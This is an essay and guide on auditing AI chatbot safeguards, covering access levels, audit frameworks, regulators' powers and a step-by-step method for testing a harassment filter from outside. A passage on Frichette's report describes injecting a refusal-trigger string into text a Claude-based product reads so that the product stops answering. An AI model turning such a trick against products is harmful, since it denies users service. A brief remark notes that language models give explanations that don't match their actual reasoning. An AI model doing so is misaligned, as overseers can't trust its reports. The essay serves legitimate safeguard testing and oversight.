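A central argument for inside access is that a system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and can miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

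They also object that an auditor with black-box access cannot see which parts a system has, and so cannot study its input or output filters separately from the rest. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because language models tend to explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they reached them.

Much of the paper's case for white-box access concerns flaws inside the model. Someone looking for a filter might learn little from the model's weights, because the filter is a separate program. Details of how the system is deployed would help far more.

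mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor of algorithms, rejects the whole argument. The author agrees that black-box access prevents auditors from studying components separately, but denies that this is a flaw. An auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding the faulty part is a job for the engineers who will fix it. An auditor paid to do both would have a conflict of interest.

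This reply works if the question is whether the homework chatbot protects pupils, but not if it is whether the company has a harassment filter, because that question is about a component. The author's audits also use all the historical data that companies hold about how their systems treated real people, and a journalist with a phone and five transcripts has no comparable data.

Auditors with inside access still need to test the system from outside. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who read only the configuration record might never discover that the filter misses half of all cruel rhymes.

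### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicates how far readers should rely on its conclusions. The third column below illustrates what an auditor at each level might be able to say about a filter.

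| Level and duration | Access that bears on safeguards | Possible conclusion about a filter | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, a switch for the safety classifiers, an overview of the safeguards | It blocked these requests when it was on | The public product may run under other settings |
| AAL-2, months or more | Power to remove and examine every safeguard, plus incident records and staff interviews | It ran as documented in the products we sampled | A product outside the sample may lack it |
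| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | It stayed on throughout the period | The company may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | The company runs no hidden version without it | Someone may have found an unknown way to cheat |

Even at AAL-1, the lowest level, an auditor can switch classifiers on and off, which is the strongest test of what a filter does. But an AAL-1 audit gives only limited assurance because the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, so the test results may not apply to the product. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the tested model is the deployed one and compares written policies with actual practice.

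Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an audit's conclusion is correct for the part examined but not for the whole. One form is "portfolio blindness", where auditors check a company's best-known product and miss a riskier one. Another is "configuration drift", where a later change, such as a looser filter threshold or a new routing rule, makes a correct finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want findings to expire when those conditions change.

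The paper recommends AAL-1, which describes the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier developers. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026 and describes the two highest levels as not yet achievable. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. A small education company could afford neither, so a scheme like this might verify the filter that a model's developer supplies but not whether a customer turned it on.

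The paper proposes these levels but doesn't test whether audits at higher levels reach more accurate conclusions. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the proposal.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

More access gives an auditor more evidence to cite, but the auditor can still cite it wrongly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this by having a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, act as the auditor and write reports on 60 passages from laws and other policy documents about AI. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied only the additional evidence, using ten versions, for a total of 600 reports.

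Some versions included "white box" evidence, meaning readings from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. One version was a trap in which the same kinds of evidence came from a different passage without the auditor's knowledge. Human reviewers scored the reports for four of the ten versions on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except misuse, which covers relying on irrelevant evidence or reading too much into it.

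| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were less useful than those based on simple notes. Reports based on both were the most useful, but they also contained more misuse of evidence than reports based on notes alone in all 60 cases. Far more material was available for the combined reports, so the improvement may not come from combining the two.

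The auditor cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence was genuine and 9.7 when it came from the wrong passage, so the number of citations would hardly have helped a reader tell the two apart. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could read the passage itself. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

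Yoo's auditor was one small language model, and the study included no human auditors, so 39 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often professionals would make this mistake. The task was also to interpret policy documents, not to test safeguards. But the same error could easily occur with a filter. An auditor might correctly report that the education company has a harassment filter, but cite a log entry showing a block on the website when the complaint concerned the phone app. That entry would not be evidence about the complaint. To rule this out, the auditor has to match the entry to the request by time, account, app and model version.

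### A test that outsiders cannot lawfully run

In at least one field, outsiders depend almost entirely on inside evidence. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard methods for testing AI safety don't work for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Testers would normally ask an image generator for prohibited content, but US law forbids researchers and the company itself to create such images deliberately. Reporting hotlines may hold the material as evidence but may not generate it. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may generate it, and it might lack the money or expertise to test AI models.

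Developers therefore report either testing legal stand-ins or not testing at all. A stand-in can fail to trigger a working safeguard. For example, some filters compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, which a harmless picture won't match. So when a system card reports no failures, the test may have been unable to detect any.

Documents about training data also leave the question open. A developer may truthfully say that it removed all the abuse images it could find, but models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with hair colour and glasses. Outsiders would need to know how the company's filters work and how they performed, but developers typically publish only general descriptions.

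Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run secure, limited tests. They acknowledge the opposing view that protecting children requires applying existing methods more consistently or changing the law, rather than new technical approaches. Britain is changing its law, and its government argued in a policy paper that developers currently can't tell when their safeguards fail. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a plan to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities as testers. According to the same document, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 the year before.

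The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to create such images. It provides a defence for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and for people who help with its online safety work. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

### Who should have to produce the records

Outside this field, testers can run the obvious test but still can't see the logs. One side of the dispute argues that a company should have to produce them, since nobody else can and it can easily look up a single request. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite accounting standards as a model, but under those standards, auditors who can't get enough evidence normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, rather than declare the accounts false. The equivalent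 for a chatbot would be "we could not establish that a filter was running", which is weaker than "there was no filter".

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. The rule is for people claiming compensation for harm, so it doesn't help journalists or researchers.

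Opponents of inside access cite privacy, security and misuse. Logs contain users' conversations, including those of people in crisis. Giving outsiders access to a company's systems creates a risk of leaks, and a public account of what a filter reads and where its threshold is set would help people get around it. Casper and colleagues also quote Google's claim to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google is partly right about safeguards, since source code doesn't show what was running on a particular day, but that is a reason to ask for the log instead.

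These objections are good reasons not to publish records, but weaker reasons to withhold them from everyone. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could use restricted software or work in secure rooms on company premises, under confidentiality agreements in either case. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Privacy is also a poor reason to withhold the log of a tester's own request, because the tester can consent to its release.

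A confidential route would also make a company's silence more informative. In the earlier example, public silence favoured the accusation by only 2.5 to 1, because many companies with proof would not publish it. If 95% of companies with proof would show it to an auditor in private, and those without proof would always refuse, a refusal would favour the accusation by 20 to 1.

### What regulators can demand

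Three European laws give regulators the power to see inside some AI systems:

- Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
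- The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can require these to provide information, explain their algorithms and give access to databases. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.
- Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can demand information from the services it regulates, including a live demonstration or test of how their systems work. It can also appoint an outside expert to report on a service. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

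A regulator with these powers could obtain most of the evidence in the first table, including a supervised test. But it can keep its findings confidential, so the public may never learn what the records showed. Yoo also cites critics of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, who found that a compulsory audit can produce a weak report when its criteria are vague and the relevance of its evidence is unclear.

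The laws also have gaps. The education company rents its model, so the AI Act's rules for model developers would apply to its supplier. The Act's separate logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet and would probably not cover a homework helper. The company is far too small for the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly covers services where users share content or search the internet, so it may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one pupil at a time.

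Under EU and UK data protection law, a tester who used a personal account can also ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The copy could include a safety flag on their messages, which would prove that some safeguard had detected the request. If the company sends only the transcript, the filter might have been off, missed the rhyme, or flagged it in a record that the company has since deleted.

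## How to design a test that separates the explanations

Few testers ever see a company's logs, but a well-planned test can still rule out some of the six explanations for an answered request. The plan has nine steps:

1. State the claim and the product.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Write down what each one predicts.
4. Choose the test items.
5. Run positive and negative controls.
6. Record the configuration.
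7. Wait for delayed action.
8. Ask the operator.
9. Word the finding to fit the evidence.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives developers a five-step process and a template of questions. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether all this is enough. An outsider is testing to find out which safeguards exist, so they have to list rival explanations instead of safeguards.

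### Stating the claim

The claim that the homework chatbot has no safeguards is too broad to test. The Institute suggests turning a sentence from a company's policy into a requirement. For example, a rule that "users are not allowed to" carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from" doing so. The education company's terms ban "harassment", so the requirement might be that safeguards must prevent pupils from getting the chatbot's help to insult a classmate.

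The Institute also recommends naming the people the safeguards should stop and stating any assumptions about them. Here that could be a pupil with a free account and no technical skill who asks directly and in English. The claim to test is then that on 3 March the phone app had no working filter against direct requests for insults.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers write a separate safeguards report for each major deployment configuration, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.

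### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "answer" means the chatbot supplies what was requested, and "block" means a visible intervention. The positive control is a request that the company's filter is known to block when it works. Each row covers the case where only one safeguard is in question.

| Explanation | Positive control, same channel | Matched harmless item | Another channel | Another account type | Repeat after some days | Later account action | Operator's log |
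| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. None exists | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | None | No filter to log |
| 2. Off or misconfigured | Answer | Answer | Block if the filter is on there | Block if the filter is on there | Block if someone corrects the setting | None | Filter listed as off |
| 3. Does not cover this | Answer if the whole channel lacks coverage, otherwise block | Answer | Block if covered | Block if covered | Answer | None | Filter on, no entry for the request |
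| 4. Missed it | Block | Answer | Usually answer | Usually answer | Usually answer; an output filter may block | None | Score below the threshold |
| 5. Acted elsewhere or only recorded | Answer | Answer | Answer or block | Answer or block | Answer, unless the account has lost access | Ban or alert; none in detect-only mode | Detection without a block |
| 6. Permitted or harmless | Block | Answer | Answer | Block if the rules there are stricter | Answer | None | Low score, or content the company allows |

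The harmless item helps show what triggers a block. It can't separate the explanations, because it gets an answer in every row. If the app blocks a request for a rhyme mocking a classmate and also blocks one praising a classmate's goal, the filter may be reacting to the word "classmate", so the first block is poor evidence that it detects harassment.

The other observations separate some pairs of explanations and leave others open.

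| Pair | What separates them | Can an outsider do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed it / off or none exists | Positive control in the same channel | Yes, with a genuine control |
| None exists / does not cover this | A block in another channel or language | Yes, if the filter covers one of them |
| Delayed action / none exists | Watching the account after the test | Only if the company acts on that account |
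| Missed it / permitted | The company's working definition of the rule | Sometimes, from the published policy |
| Off everywhere / none exists | Configuration record | No |
| Off in the app / never attached to the app | Configuration record | No |
| Detect-only mode / off | Log of the tested request | No |

In each of the last three pairs, both explanations would produce the same behaviour in every chat, so more requests won't separate them. A tester left with one of these pairs should ask the company instead.

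Testers should write down and date their predictions before sending any requests, because people can make almost any result fit the explanation they prefer. Suppose the app answers a request on Monday and refuses it on Thursday. A critic could call this a hasty repair, and the company could call it proof that the filter worked all along. The table shows that a corrected setting would produce this pattern, but so would an output filter that blocks only some answers.

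The filter may also have improved between the two days. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to deal with newly discovered weaknesses. If the tested product were updated that often, Thursday's test would be of a different system.

### Harmless test strings

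In the early 1990s, antivirus researchers agreed on a safe positive control, the EICAR test file. Named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, it contains a harmless 68-character string that most antivirus programs treat as if it were a virus. In *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, EICAR compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office bin to test the smoke detector. Apache SpamAssassin provides a similar string for email in *The GTUBE* and asks developers of spam filters to add a rule that triggers on it.

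If a scanner reacts to the EICAR file, it is on and reads files in that location. If it then lets a real virus through, it must have missed the virus or not read that file. EICAR also supplies the test file in a zip archive, and in a second archive that contains the first. If a scanner detects the plain file but not the doubly zipped one, it is running and has a gap in its coverage.

*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for testing antivirus software, warns that detecting the file doesn't show that a scanner has the right settings or can detect any real virus. Support for the file is also voluntary, so a scanner that ignores it may be working perfectly.

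At least one AI company has documented something similar. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made Claude return a refusal, so they could check how their apps handled one. In May 2026, Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* reported that the string no longer worked. By then, it also no longer appeared in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*.

Frichette had described how anyone who could get the string into text that a Claude-based product read could make the product stop answering. That may be why Anthropic withdrew it.

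While the string worked, a tester could have used it to check whether a homework chatbot built on Claude showed pupils Anthropic's refusals, but not whether Anthropic's classifiers recognised a cruel rhyme or whether the education company had its own filter.

The education company could add a test phrase to its own filter. A parent or journalist could then type the phrase into the phone app, and a block would prove that the filter was on and was checking messages from the app. To limit the problem Frichette described, the filter could react only when the phrase is the entire message. The EICAR file has a similar restriction. Some scanners had reacted to any file that contained the string, so in 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies agreed that the string must come first in the file, with nothing after it except a few blank characters.

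### Finding a positive control without a test string

Without a test string, a tester needs a real request that the filter is known to block. The company could supply one, or the tester may have seen the product block one before. The tester could also find one through a different channel of the same product, such as the education company's website.

The test needs a request that the filter has been seen to block. If the request is only one that the filter ought to block, an answer could mean that the filter is off or that it has never recognised such requests. AMTSO describes a similar mistake in antivirus testing, where some testers assumed that a product able to detect a real virus would also detect a simulation of it. Scanners didn't need to detect these harmless fragments, but companies added detection for them to avoid bad scores.

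Suppose the website blocks a request for an insulting rhyme 20 times out of 20. The true block rate for that request is then at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If 2% of all requests fail by accident, the chance of 20 accidental failures in a row is negligible. The tester can now use that request as a control in the phone app.

### One control for each category and layer

A positive control is evidence only about the safeguard it triggers. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy category, so if one Claude model blocks a malware request, that shows nothing about its biology safeguards or about another model's safeguards.

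A control that triggers one layer of safeguards doesn't show that another layer is on. If the homework chatbot blocks a request about weapons, the block may come from the supplier's built-in protections, and the education company's harassment filter may still be off. A refusal written by the model doesn't show that a filter is on either, because the model would have written it without one.

Output filters are especially hard to check this way. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical system, an input classifier rejects harmful requests immediately, and an output classifier checks the request and the answer together. If the input classifier blocks a control request, the model never produces an answer for the output classifier to check. To test the output classifier from outside, the tester would need a harmless-looking request that leads the model to write something forbidden, and few testers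 can produce one reliably. Asking the operator to switch off the input classifier for a supervised test would be simpler and safer.

### Choosing items

The test items should represent the requests named in the claim. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests, and the developer's whole argument depends on that set being representative. For the homework chatbot, teachers could list the kinds of insult pupils ask for, and the tester could write one direct request for each.

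The requests should also clearly break the company's published rules, because when a model answers a borderline request, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards failed or the rules allow the answer. Before the test, two people could read the requests alongside the policy and remove any they disagree about. After the test, someone should read the answers. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. An outsider usually has no version without safeguards for comparison, but can still separate full answers from partial ones.

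Each item also needs a harmless match of similar length and wording. The GovAI report recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards wrongly block harmless requests, and an outsider can use the matched items to estimate that rate.

### How many items to send

The number of items depends on how often a safeguard has to block such requests to count as working. Suppose the tester decides on at least 10%. A safeguard that visibly blocks 10% of items lets each one through with probability 0.9, so it lets *n* independent items through with probability 0.9^*n*. This falls below 5% for the first time at 29 items:

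0.9^28 = 0.052

0.9^29 = 0.047

If the app answers all 29 requests, the tester can reject, at the 95% confidence level, the hypothesis that a safeguard visibly blocks at least 10% of such requests. Other definitions of a working safeguard require a different number of requests.

| Lowest visible block rate that counts as working | Independent items needed, all without a block |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
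| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The tester should choose the rate before the test and explain the choice. A company could hardly object to 10%, because a filter that catches fewer than one insult in ten gives pupils little protection.

The 29 items must be independent. If they come in pairs of near-duplicates whose results have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs 44 items to match 29 independent ones. The tester must also detect the blocks. Software that recognises only 80% of them would reduce a 10% block rate to an observed 8%, so the tester would need 36 independent items.

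One failed request changes the result, but it is weak evidence of a filter. If harmless requests fail by accident 2% of the time, there is a 44% chance that at least one of 29 items will fail by accident. The tester should therefore repeat the failed item and its harmless match several times. If the item fails every time and the match never does, the app probably has a safeguard.

### When the positive control also gets through

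The same 29 answers can support quite different conclusions, depending on the controls.

Suppose the tester sends three positive controls through the phone app, and it blocks all three but answers the harmless request matched to each. The filter is then on, reads messages from the app, and blocks requests where the tester can see it. The 29 answers therefore measure the filter's performance on this kind of request, which it blocks less than 10% of the time. The filter probably missed the requests, or the company's rules allow the answers. The filter's coverage could also have a narrow gap, for example if the controls were in English and the items in Welsh.

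Suppose the app answers all three controls, each of which the website blocked 20 times out of 20. If the same filter were working in the app, it would let each control through no more than about 14% of the time, and all three about 0.3% of the time if the controls are independent. The result would therefore favour, by about 370 to 1, the explanation that the filter does not visibly block in the app.

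The 29 answers are no longer evidence of the filter's accuracy, because there is little reason to think it could have blocked them. The website's blocks prove that the company has a filter, which leaves three explanations: the filter is off in the app, it doesn't read messages from the app, or it reads them but doesn't visibly act on what it detects.

A tester who sent 29 items without a genuine control could not rule out either set of conclusions, or the possibility that no filter exists anywhere. Three well-chosen controls can therefore be more useful than doubling the number of items.

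This comparison works only if the tester changes one thing at a time. If the website test used a paid account and the app test a free one, the account type could explain the difference. Sending the controls alternately through the website and the app on the same day also makes it less likely that an update between the two tests caused the difference.

### Recording the configuration

For each request, the tester should save:

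- The date, time and time zone
- The product, app version and displayed model name
- The account type, registered age, country and language
- Any settings, custom instructions, saved memory or attached files
- The full response, including any notice, error code or stop reason
- The time of any later change to the chat or account

Counting errors would miss classifier refusals, because Anthropic's API reports them as successful responses. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, only a request that fails the company's input or copyright checks returns an error, with code 400.

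Each test item needs a new conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, after a classifier refuses a message, later requests in that conversation will also be refused until the developer removes or rewords the message or clears the history. Ten refusals in one conversation may therefore mean that only one item triggered the classifier. A switch to a fallback model can also stay in effect for about an hour in the same conversation.

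### Waiting for delayed action

Some safeguards act only after repeated misuse, so one cruel rhyme could not test them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans the user if the requests continue. In severe cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

The tester should keep each account open after the last request and check it on a fixed schedule. If bans take ten days on average, the checks should continue for 30 days. A second account that has sent only harmless requests provides a control. If both accounts lose access, the cause is probably something other than the content. For the homework chatbot, the tester should also check the email account of the teacher or parent who would receive an alert.

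The tester shouldn't try to evade the company's monitoring, because a suspension is one of the results the test is meant to detect. But a suspension can cut the content test short. If the company suspends the account after 12 answered items, the remaining 17 have no result, and the upper limit on the visible block rate for single requests is 22% instead of 10%.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by testing account bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, but lets them continue. A second team then measures how much bans slow a user down. An outsider can use this method only with the company's cooperation. The GovAI report notes that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and don't fully address access controls or monitoring after release. A tester who waits may therefore learn something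 the company's published results don't cover.

### Law, terms of use and harmless substitutes

Some content, most clearly child sexual abuse material, is illegal to create even for a test. Kale and colleagues identify this as a field where outsiders must depend on other evidence. Laws on other content and on access to computer systems differ between countries, so anyone planning a test on a dangerous subject should get legal advice first.

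A company's terms of use may also forbid the test. In the homework example, a tester who posed as a pupil may have broken the terms just by giving a false age. The company could close the account or, in some cases, bring a legal claim. A tester can ask for written permission or check whether the company runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers use bug bounty platforms and specialist testing organisations to get evidence from third parties.

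A tester who asks the company for permission can no longer test covertly. As a compromise, the two can agree on a period of several months during which the tester may run the test. The company then knows about the test but has little reason to run its product differently on any one day.

The best test item is usually the mildest request that clearly breaks the rule. Asking for a rhyme about an invented classmate tests a harassment filter without hurting anyone or using a real pupil's name or photo. For a subject such as weapons, the tester can often tell from the first lines whether the model refused, and doesn't need to collect or publish the rest.

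Mild test items limit what the test can show, however. A chatbot that writes a harmless insult might still refuse to help with a threat, and an item that is too mild may not break the company's rules at all. When the only realistic items are dangerous, an outsider should leave the test to a body with legal authority and secure facilities, and report what remains unknown.

### Telling the operator and asking for records

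The tester should tell the company about the result before publishing it, and immediately if the flaw could cause serious harm, even if doing so spoils a later comparison. The company needs the exact requests, times and account names to find the matching records, but the published version can leave out dangerous details.

"Do you have safeguards?" invites a reply about policies. Questions based on the six explanations are harder to answer vaguely:

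1. Did this product have a filter for harassment on 3 March?
2. Was it on and set to block?
3. Did it read messages from the phone app?
4. What score did it give these requests, and what was the threshold?
5. Did any system or person act on them later?
6. Do your rules forbid these answers?

The tester should ask for a record from 3 March with each reply, since a screenshot taken after the complaint would show only the current setting. If the company refuses to provide records, the published finding should include its answer and treat the remaining explanations as unresolved.

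The AI Security Institute also recommends that developers share their evidence with third parties for criticism, and outside testers should do the same. A second team with the item list, the written predictions and the saved responses can check the labels and repeat the test on a later version of the system. The Institute advises developers to repeat their tests regularly.

### Wording the finding

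A tester doesn't need to complete every step before publishing. A journalist with one transcript and a deadline can accurately report what the app wrote and when, but would need more evidence to make a stronger claim.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- |
| "The phone app answered this request on 3 March." | The complete transcript and configuration |
| "The app answered all 29 of our requests for insults." | Items chosen in advance, all results reported, and answers read by a person |
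| "The app visibly blocks fewer than 10% of requests like these." | 29 independent items without a block, and evidence that the tester would recognise one |
| "The website blocked requests that the app answered." | The same controls sent through both on the same day and account type, with harmless matches answered in both |
| "The app has a filter, but it missed these requests." | Controls blocked in the app in the same category and language, harmless matches answered, and a policy that clearly forbids the answers |
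| "We saw no action against the account in 30 days." | Regular checks of the account and of anywhere an alert should arrive |
| "The harassment filter was not running in the app on 3 March." | A configuration record or log that matches the time, account, app and version |
| "No safeguard was operating." | Inside evidence about every layer at that time: the model's training, hidden instructions, filters, routing and account monitoring |

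A tester needs controls to establish which claim the results support: that the website blocked requests the app answered, or that the app's filter missed them.

"No safeguard was operating" is the hardest claim to support, because it covers safeguards the tester has never heard of. A single refusal that day would also disprove it, if the refusal came from the model's training.
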